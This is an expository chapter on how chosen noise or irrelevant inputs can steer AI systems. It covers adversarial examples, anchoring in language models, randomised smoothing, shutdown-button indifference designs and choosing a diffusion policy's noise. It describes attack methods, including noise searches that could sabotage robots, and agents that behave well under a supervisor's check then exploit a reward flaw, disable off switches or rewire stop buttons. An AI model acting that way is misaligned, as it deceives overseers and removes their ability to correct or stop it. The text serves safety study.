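The proof that noise cannot steer an agent assumes that the input can affect the action only through the agent's belief. A neural network does not automatically meet this condition. It multiplies each input by weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, then adds up the results and passes them through further layers of the same kind. Even an input that carries no evidence about the task affects the output unless its weights are zero or its effects along different paths cancel, and ordinary training does not ensure either.

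Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so if a sensor line carried only zeros during training, its weights keep their random starting values unless the designer added a penalty that shrinks unused weights. If the line carried static, training fits its weights to coincidences between the static and the right answers. Suppose a linear model learns from a million examples to predict a quantity whose unpredictable part has a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 of its inputs are static with the same standard deviation. The weight on each static input typically ends up at about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001 in size. New static then moves the prediction by only about 0.1, but a sender who knows the weights can move it by about 8 by setting each of these inputs to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight.

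### Random signs and chosen signs

A simpler case shows where the difference comes from. A network has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and its output is the weighted sum. The sender changes every input by +0.01 or −0.01, so each change moves the output up or down by 0.001. The total shift depends on how the sender picks the signs:

- Random signs: √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1
- Signs matched to the weights: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

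Independent random changes to n inputs mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with √n. Matched changes all add up, so their sum grows with n. The ratio is √n, which is 100 here and would be 1,000 for a network with a million inputs.

The chance that random signs match every weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the chance that they produce a shift of even 1 is less than one in 10²¹. An engineer who tried a billion random lines would probably never see a shift above 0.7, and might conclude that the input is harmless. But robustness to typical random noise is weak evidence of robustness to noise chosen to shift the output.

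Suppose the sorting robot uses this network, the photograph alone gives an output of 5, and a positive output means the left bin. In practice, real static will never change the bin. The steering capacity is still 1 bit, because a sender who knows the weights can leave the output at 5 or bring it down to −5. A sender who doesn't know the weights is like the sender without the list of responses, but can learn more easily, because a sender who sees the output can work out a linear network's weights one by one.

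### Adversarial perturbations

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, some of them invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. Christian Szegedy and others had discovered this effect and found that the same altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or training data, so a sender may not need access to the target network. Digital images often store brightness in steps of 1/255, and a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. But many tiny changes can add up if they align with the network's weights. The paper calls this "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to the signal that best fits its weights even when other signals are much larger.

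"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of networks that classify handwritten digits. The tests changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. These changes were chosen to cause errors but left the digits readable to people. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, since networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2 percent of the altered images with one kind of noise and 90.4 percent with another. Training a network on images altered to cause errors, known as adversarial training, reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent.

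The linear account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks respond significantly less linearly along the adversarial direction than along a random one, contrary to the theory's basic assumption. A rival explanation, reviewed in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), is that the adversarial changes carry "non-robust features", patterns that help to tell the categories apart but are easy to alter. Researchers have trained working classifiers on adversarial images alone. If this explanation is right, the network has some reason to use the patterns, and adversarial images are not purely cases of reacting to noise. The calculation with 10,000 weights holds either way, because it applies even to weights that training never changed.

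The problem persists in current systems that take both images and text. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), adding an image encoder to a language model greatly expands the ways to attack it, including ways to make it produce toxic text. The most effective remedy in that work, which improves robustness but does not guarantee it, was an encoder adversarially trained on a large scale with both images and text. Under strong attack, training the whole system around such an encoder raised accuracy on questions about images by 11.7 percent over plugging a robust encoder into an existing model.

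### Opponents that win by falling over

A sender who cannot alter an agent's inputs directly may still control something the agent sees. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots that had learned to play physical games by competing against copies of themselves for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, without giving the blocker access to the runner's weights.

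The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, yet the runner lost 86 percent of its games against it, compared with 47 percent against a normal blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99 percent of its games against the same blocker, so it had been losing because of what it observed, not because of any physical obstruction.

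Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1 percent of games. A test with random opponents would therefore have missed the weakness, just as a test with random signs misses the large shift in the linear case. The dimension argument also fits the finding that robots with human-like bodies, which involve more observations, were more vulnerable than simpler four-legged ones.

An opponent's position is usually useful information. Against a normal blocker, the runner lost 78 percent of games when it could not see its opponent, compared with 47 percent when it could. Further training against the fallen blocker protected the runner from that blocker, but the researchers then trained another that beat it by physically getting in the way.

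Great skill in ordinary play doesn't remove such weaknesses. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) reports that policies trained specifically against superhuman Go programs beat them more than 77 percent of the time but lose to amateur players.

### Anchoring in people

People also react to numbers they have no reason to use. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. This is the anchoring effect, in which an initial number draws later estimates towards it. The experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, as Kahneman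 later explained in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, so they were sending a signal through a channel that the participants took for noise.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent the effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Birte Englich and others in which legal professionals rolled two dice, which were in fact loaded, before choosing a prison sentence. Those who rolled a total of 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who rolled a total of 9 gave 7.81 months.

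Imperatrice and colleagues adapted this test for Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities to other software instead of writing text. They gave it the same shoplifting case 5,500 times, each time preceded by a sentence reporting the sum of two dice, and asked for a prison term from 3 to 9 months. The average term was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 after a 9, about an eighth of the human difference. The average rose from 6.34 months after a 2 to 6.81 after a 12, although it fell slightly between 2 and 4. A program that rounded these averages to whole months would impose six months after a 2 and seven after a 12.

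### Random numbers in prompts

Tests on language models give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before factual questions, such as how much a pelican weighs. They asked each of 40 questions up to 100 times with the sentence and as often without it, and counted an effect if the difference was statistically significant and the answers changed by more than 20 percent on average. The sentence affected 67.5 percent of questions for a Llama model with a billion parameters, 12.8 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for a large Qwen model that reasoned before answering. Telling two smaller models to think carefully led to slightly more affected questions. Because this measure counts changes in either direction, it detects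 influence but not steering towards the number.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested directly whether it helps to tell a model that a number is random. Each of 50 factual questions came with a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and another that it came from a reliable source. The anchoring index compares the estimates that follow the high and the low number:

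index = [ln(estimate after high) − ln(estimate after low)] / [ln(high) − ln(low)]

An index of 0 means the estimates don't follow the number at all, and 1 means they move in full proportion to it.

| Model | Index when labelled random | 95% interval | Index when labelled reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.49 |
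| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.94 to 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.23 to 2.2 | −0.37 |

When the prompt called the number reliable, Sol's and Sonnet's estimates were 40 to 50 percent higher after the high number than after the low one. When the prompt called the same number random, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini with high reasoning barely used the number under either label, perhaps because it could already answer most of the questions without it. The intervals for the last two models are too wide to support a conclusion.

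Telling a strong current model that a number is random can remove the number's average effect on its answers to factual questions. The same kinds of model followed random identifiers when Ezaki and colleagues asked them to select requests at random, but that task had no single best answer. The effect also seems to depend on what the model knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found an anchoring index of exactly 0 for gpt-oss-120b on known facts, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities such as the prices of fictional goods. Bose points out that this may be rational, because the number was the only clue available.

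Instructions to ignore a number work less reliably when the number looks relevant. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and related models other people's predictions as hints, and found that telling the models to ignore the hints was not enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined models that grade other models' work and can see scores from earlier evaluations. In one task with GPT-4.1, these scores lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and a warning removed the loss. In another, the warning stopped the size of the earlier score from affecting grades, but grades still shifted whenever a score was present. A sender could then no longer steer the grades by choosing the score, but could still steer them by choosing whether to include one. Leaving out the earlier scores prevents both kinds of steering.

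The results also depend on how the test is designed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on nine models, varying the question, how the number appeared, and other details, and showed that these choices can lead to opposite conclusions. A more basic limit is that Jhang fixed two numbers per question in advance and did not search for the ones that would move the answer most. The near-zero averages for Sol and Sonnet therefore come from a test closer to one with random signs than to one with matched signs.

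Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the anchoring effect through Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Largely the same connections carried the effect of low and high numbers. The connections were less similar between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions, so a defence that blocks them in one may fail in the other.

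### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant words can change a model's answer even if they suggest no alternative. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowers the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds to a third relative to any word whose score stays the same. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, which cuts the odds to a tenth. The single word "Calculator." lowers it by only 0.2, so a coherent but irrelevant sentence does more harm here than a stray word.

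Part of the reason lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier words. Each attention head, one of many such units in the model, gives every word i a score sᵢ and then a weight of

exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so every added word takes some weight from the others. If the ten words of a question each score 5 and a thousand irrelevant words each score 0, the irrelevant words together receive 40 percent of the weight. Kukreja and colleagues found a similar shift in what they call intrusion heads. These heads attended partly to the irrelevant text and added related words to the model's working state, but "Berlin" lost support mainly because the heads passed on less information from the question.

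Stopping about ten attention heads, roughly 1 percent of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distractions across four tasks. Replacing the model's final internal state with the one from a run without the distraction recovered 97.6 percent, but this requires already knowing which text to leave out. A broader repair to the middle layers also removed 45 to 87 percent of the boost that helpful text gave the correct answer.

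Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent this, and a model can make a distraction part of its reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractions resembling the question made reasoning models think for longer and answer less accurately. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than their base models did, and that these mentions were much more common in wrong answers.

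### Randomised smoothing

The main reply to all this is that a designer can prove limits on what chosen noise can do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do so for any classifier f that copes well with random noise. The method makes many copies of an input x, adds fresh noise ε to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. The smoothed classifier is

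g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

where each component of ε has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

A sender who changes x only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so f receives nearly the same mixture of inputs and the answers cannot change much. Let p be the proportion of noisy copies that receive the most common answer, and let r be the length of the sender's change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared components. In the worst case, the change lowers p to

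Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The answer keeps its majority, and so cannot change, as long as

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and 90 percent agreement among the noisy copies, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. With 99 percent agreement, it is 1.16.

The formula is consistent with the dimension argument even though it omits the number of inputs, because the length of the random noise grows with that number. With 10,000 inputs, random noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 50, so the classifier must withstand random noise of that length for the guarantee to cover chosen changes of length 0.64. Robustness to random noise implies robustness only to chosen changes that are shorter by a factor of roughly √n.

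In the linear example, where the photograph's output is 5, the formula gives a radius of 0.5 for any σ. The sender's 10,000 changes of 0.01 have a total length of 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, and they do change the bin. Smoothing doesn't change this network's answers because the classifier is linear. It helps only if the underlying classifier has learned to cope with large amounts of noise.

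Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that correctly labelled 49 percent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a guarantee that no change of length up to 0.5 would alter those labels. A change of that length could shift one colour value of one pixel by half its range. Spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, it would shift each value by a third of one brightness step.

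The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, which doesn't help if the answer is wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the classifier is certain to keep giving the same wrong answer. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the designer estimates p from a limited number of runs. Establishing with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 99.9 percent takes about 6,900 runs, all with the same answer.

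*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only a ball around the input, although researchers have developed versions for other shapes. A ball suits small errors in a camera image, but not a sender who writes the whole input. Flipping one bit of the sorting robot's static from 0 to 1 changes the input by a distance of 1, which is outside a radius of 0.64. The method suits an irrelevant sentence in a prompt even less well, because there is no natural distance of this kind between words. The proof also requires the added noise to be random, so it fails if the sender can tamper with the numbers that smoothing uses.

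## Agents built to disregard a signal their operators control

The sender may be the AI's own operator, who can have good reason to want the AI to treat the signal as noise. A stop button is useful only if pressing it changes what the AI does. But an AI that considers the button when planning may achieve its goals better by blocking it, or by provoking someone into pressing it. The designer therefore wants the signal to control the AI's actions without affecting its plans.

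*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI's obvious countermove is to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonator.

### Interruptions the agent doesn't learn to avoid

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) sought to keep an operator's interruptions from affecting what an agent learns in reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error from rewards. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although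 the designer considers the boxes outside more important.

The robot learns this because it experiences the interruption as part of its environment, like the rain. Orseau and Armstrong instead made the interruption part of the agent, as a temporary replacement for its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If π is the agent's own policy and h is the history so far, the probability of action a is

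θ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a|h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a|h)

Here I(h) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the operator has sent a signal. θ is the maximum probability that the interruption takes effect, and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy the agent then follows, such as "stop moving". If the agent always obeyed from the start, it might never explore some situations, so θ begins below 1 and rises towards it. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

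Suppose the agent's own policy is to keep moving and the interruption policy is to stop. When θ is one half, the button's steering capacity is 0.32 bits per step, and it approaches 1 bit as θ approaches 1. The agent still learns the same policy it would have learned if the capacity were zero.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

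r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. Another method, Sarsa, moves the estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If the operator forces a bad action, Sarsa counts its cost against the step that led there. Q-learning doesn't, because the best action in s′ is worth the same whether or not the operator allows it.

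Orseau and Armstrong proved that the difference matters with a small example in which γ is 0.5. An agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step, or take a route that gives 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator may force a move that gives no reward. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to prefer the route, while Sarsa learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Safe Sarsa fixes this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy when updating the estimate, even if the operator forced a different action.

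The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require finitely many states and an agent that keeps trying every action in each. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They offered it as a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe. Scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown every night at 2 am, may also need a different solution, because the agent should expect and prepare for them.

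An agent can also handle interruptions badly without any motive to avoid them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on web tasks in which the user changed the request partway through, and found that even capable models often kept working from outdated assumptions.

### How learning algorithms respond to overrides

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions before they take effect, including safety filters and physical damage. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, a 2026 paper on drones, calls such work the closest formal match for its own problem.

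In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The reward for honest work is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

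Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, a "virtual" Sarsa with the same correction as Safe Sarsa, and evolution strategies, which adjust a policy by trial and error to raise its total reward. Their tests included two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

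| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward from its choice | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 | Yes | No |

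In the supervisor experiment, each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned as if their chosen actions always took effect, so the supervisor caught them every time. Ordinary Sarsa took account of future overrides but not of the one affecting its current action, and it avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, behaving well in the check and exploiting the flaw afterwards. According to Langlois and Everitt, the agents with the lowest reward were arguably the best ones to have, because the supervisor could see from their failures that the reward was flawed.

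The drawback is that a Q-learning agent that ignores an operator's override also ignores its own drunkenness from the whisky, because both are changes to its actions. A designer can sometimes separate the two by recording the drunken stumble as an event in the environment and the override as a change of action, but must know in advance which changes the agent should take into account.

### Acting as if an event has probability zero

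A designer can also build indifference into an agent's goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a version of Armstrong's method for an agent that acts, observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. Its utility is

- U_N, its normal utility, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f, where U_S rewards shutting down, if somebody does

The compensation f depends on the agent's first action:

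f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

The correction term f makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that, until a press, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises its normal utility function, U_N, and believes nobody will press the button. After a press, f is fixed and the agent can gain only by shutting down.

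Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the agent's button after tails. The formula calculates the value of this plan on the condition that nothing presses the button. Under that condition the coin must have landed heads, so the plan's value is 10. The agent therefore acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news.

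Armstrong proposed a similar design for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Suppose a depot manager asks an oracle how many parcels will arrive tomorrow, and rewards it for accuracy. A forecast of zero might come true simply because the manager reads it and closes the depot. To prevent this, the manager sends the forecast down a noisy wire that erases one message in a thousand, and scores the oracle only when the message is lost. The expected score of a forecast is

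0.001 × E[score | forecast erased]

The factor of 0.001 doesn't change which forecast is best, so the oracle predicts what would happen if its message were erased unread, even if it knows that the manager will almost certainly read it.

The design needs noise because the oracle's assumption should change its expectations about the future but not its beliefs about the past. If messages went unread only when the manager was ill, the oracle would forecast for a depot with a sick manager, whereas random erasure implies nothing about the manager's health. In *JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events*, Armstrong explains that the noise doesn't have to be truly random as long as the oracle can't work out its consequences. The oracle must also be unable to influence the noise, because under this scoring rule, doubling the chance of erasure would double its expected score.

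The same post examines what happens when evidence contradicts a belief that an agent cannot give up. An agent that assigns zero probability to John F. Kennedy's assassination would have sent Kennedy's guards home beforehand. Afterwards, it would attribute the films and witnesses to a conspiracy. As its attempts to expose the conspiracy failed, it would come to expect more evidence of the same kind, and might eventually conclude that an unrepeatable miracle had killed Kennedy. By then its predictions would be almost the same as those of an agent that accepts the assassination, so the false belief would no longer give the designer much control.

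The oracle faces this problem once it sees the manager act on its forecast. If it must assume that the wire erased the message, the best remaining explanation may be that the manager has another way to read it. The oracle then has an incentive to write forecasts that influence the manager, which the design was meant to prevent. Scoring it only on erased messages doesn't remove this incentive, because it will plan for the rare case in which a message was erased but the manager learned it anyway. Before the oracle sees such evidence, that case is too improbable to affect its answer. Armstrong therefore proposes resetting the oracle after someone reads its message. A reset doesn't suit an agent that has to keep working and remember what happened.

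### Agents that assume they influence nobody

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* applies a similar idea to every other agent at once. LCDT is a variant of causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best causal consequences. An LCDT agent first draws a diagram of what causes what. It then cuts the last link on every path from its own decision to a decision by someone else or by its future self. It replaces each cut influence with a fixed prior guess about its own action, then chooses the best action in the edited diagram. It can still model its influence on people, but it ignores that influence when it decides.

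LCDT is meant to prevent deception. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving in use earns 4. An ordinary planner may behave well at first to get past the overseer. An LCDT agent assumes its action cannot change what the overseer does, so it sees no benefit in waiting and misbehaves at once, when developers can still correct it.

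The method prevents the agent from deliberately using its influence, even for harmless purposes. The agent would have no reason to ask a person to open a door, and if a person decided its reward, it would be indifferent between all its actions. The protection also depends on the agent's world model labeling people as agents. It disappears if the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent.

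Commenters on the post raised further problems. One imagined an LCDT agent that burns a kite while someone is flying it. Because the agent assumes its action can't affect the person's choices, it may be certain that the kite is gone and still expect the person to steer it. LCDT's defenders accepted this inconsistency because it arises only at the moment of decision and doesn't affect what the agent learns. They also had a narrower use in mind, where the agent imitates an idealised hierarchy of people consulting one another without needing to influence anyone. But one defender called it a real concern that an accurate simulation of people may itself contain agents, because an LCDT agent would misjudge any adjustment that worked through them.

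Another objection is that an LCDT agent assumes it can't change which button a person presses, but it can still rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. By the same reasoning, it could disconnect its own stop button, because the wire is not an agent. The defence is that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so developers would see it in training. The commenter replied that developers would correct only the cases they noticed, and the others would remain.

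### Not resisting a signal and not guarding it

An agent that gains nothing by blocking a signal may also gain nothing by keeping it working. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, or save a little effort by leaving that feature out. Suppose the shortcut raises the agent's normal utility from 100 to 100.01 but lowers its shutdown utility from 0 to −1,000, because the machines would keep running. The compensation f cancels the loss, so the agent values the shortcut at 100.01 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore takes the shortcut, and would do so however small the gain and however dangerous the machines.

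A variant called causal indifference repairs this part. As Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control*, the agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

where "do" means that the agent imagines someone outside the system setting the button, whatever the agent has done. The shortcut now scores 100.01 − 1,000 = −899.99, compared with 100 for machines that stop, so the agent keeps the shutdown function. It also gains nothing from building the arm in the coin example, because imagining an unpressed button no longer implies that the coin landed heads.

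But causal indifference doesn't give the agent a motive to make sure the operator is well informed. The formula also doesn't depend on who presses the button. If a thief copies the operator's remote control, both terms stay the same, and the agent gains nothing by checking who sent the signal or by raising the alarm. An ordinary reward maximiser might well resist the thief, but it would have the same reason to resist the operator.

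One could instead give the agent a reason to care whether a signal reflects what the operator wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent learns a person's values and acts on them, so it treats the person's instructions as evidence of those values. According to Carey and Everitt, such an agent may ignore an instruction if the person is not fully rational or if its initial assumptions are wrong. If the agent can reject a thief's command because it looks mistaken, it can also reject a genuine command that looks mistaken.

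Carey and Everitt proposed requiring an agent to obey shutdown requests, to ensure that the person makes one whenever it is needed, and to remain safe to shut down at any time. They proved that an agent meeting all three conditions benefits the person on average. However, checking the last two conditions directly requires knowing the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that would have much less need for a stop button. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, it is an open problem to build an agent that preserves its stop button without trying to prevent or cause a press.

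Operators can instead protect the signal without relying on the agent's motives. Orseau and Armstrong suggested that an interruption could require a digitally signed message, so that only people the designers chose could trigger it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers place shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. A signature stops an attacker who has only watched the channel, but not one who steals the signing key or cuts the wire. The operator has to detect those attacks, because an indifferent agent has no reason to report them.

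## Steering a system by choosing its random numbers

A designer has to build an AI to obey a stop signal, but generative models already respond to random numbers because they work by turning that noise into text, images or robot movements.

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 to select one. Suppose the sorting robot uses a language model to decide where to put a parcel, and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.60, "right" 0.39 and "return" 0.01. The software picks "left" if u is below 0.60, "right" if u is between 0.60 and 0.99, and "return" if u is above 0.99. A sender who sets u to 0.995 makes the software pick "return" every time.

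Diffusion models and their close relatives, flow-matching models, start from a whole vector of Gaussian noise. In flow matching, training mixes a recorded action a with noise w in varying proportions τ:

x = (1 − τ) a + τ w

A network learns to predict w − a, the direction from the action to the noise, given the mixture and what the robot observes. To produce a new action, the robot starts from pure noise, at τ = 1, and takes small steps against the predicted direction until τ reaches 0. Flow matching and DDIM, the usual diffusion sampler in robotics, add no fresh noise during these steps, though some other diffusion samplers do. With these two methods, the observation and the starting noise determine the action, so choosing the noise selects one of the actions the model can produce.

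### Training one network to choose another's noise

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, used this to improve robots without changing the weights of the policies that controlled them. They treated the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment and trained a second, smaller network, the actor, to choose its noise. The full method repeats five steps:

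1. The actor looks at the scene and picks a noise vector.
2. The frozen policy turns the vector into an action, the robot carries it out, and the system records the action, the reward and the new scene.
3. A value network learns from these records how much future reward each action brings.
4. A second value network learns the same for noise vectors. The system draws random vectors, runs them through the frozen policy, and looks up the value of the resulting actions in the first network.
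5. The actor shifts towards noise that the second network rates highly.

Step 4 needs only computation, not a robot. It helps because many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action, so one trial of an action gives information about all the noise vectors that lead to it. In a simulated task, a simpler version that learned the value of noise directly needed about twice as many samples.

That simpler version was enough for the experiments on real robots. A policy trained on ten human demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice episodes with chosen noise, it succeeded in 9 of 10. Ten attempts is a small test, but a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. A standard reinforcement-learning method given the same amount of practice never succeeded. Wagenmaker and colleagues also steered π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3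 billion parameters. Its success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20 after 80 practice episodes.

The sender only has to submit noise and see the resulting action, so the method could be used on a model whose weights are secret. The sender also chooses the reward. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians in a corridor. By changing which behaviour they penalised, the researchers got one frozen policy to keep left, keep right, or stay within 2.5 metres of the centre line. The robot reached its destination almost as reliably as before while it learned to keep right or stay near the centre, and slightly less reliably while it learned to keep left.

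### Golden tickets

The chosen noise can even stay the same whatever the robot sees. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced the fresh noise that a policy draws before each action with a single fixed vector. They tried many vectors for a few episodes each, kept the best, and tested it from new starting positions. For 46 of 51 tasks, they found a vector that beat fresh noise, which they called a golden ticket. In three of the other tasks, the policy already succeeded every time with fresh noise, and in the remaining two the best vector did worse.

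| Task | Success with fresh noise | Success with the best fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a can (simulated) | 42.8% | 95.0% |
| Picking up a cube (real) | 80% | 98% |
| Assembling a piston (real) | 60% | 88% |
| Threading (simulated) | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg (simulated) | 52.2% | 42.6% |

The search for the cube task took about half an hour and compared only six vectors. One of them made the robot miss the cube in 48 of 50 attempts, so a saboteur could have used the same search.

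The figure of 46 is somewhat generous because it includes a simulated task, putting a spoon on a towel, where only one of three searches found a vector that beat the 82 percent success rate of fresh noise. Tickets don't transfer reliably between tasks. In a set of ten simulated tasks, one vector succeeded every time on one task and never on four others. A sender who wants a particular result therefore needs to know which task the robot will do. A sender could also make a robot dependable at one job and useless at another.

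The difficulty of the search depends on how common good vectors are, which has little to do with how many numbers each vector contains. Among 200 random vectors of 28 numbers for the can task, only 2.5 percent beat fresh noise. In another task with vectors of 1,600 numbers, more than half did. A random search would therefore need 40 tries on average to find a good vector for the can task, but fewer than two for the other. Patil and colleagues have no theory that explains why fixed noise works so well.

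### The cost of an unlikely action

A sampler that draws k fair bits can receive 2ᵏ different strings. If an action has probability p, then a fraction p of these strings lead to it, and a sender who wants the action must choose from that fraction. This takes

log₂(1/p)

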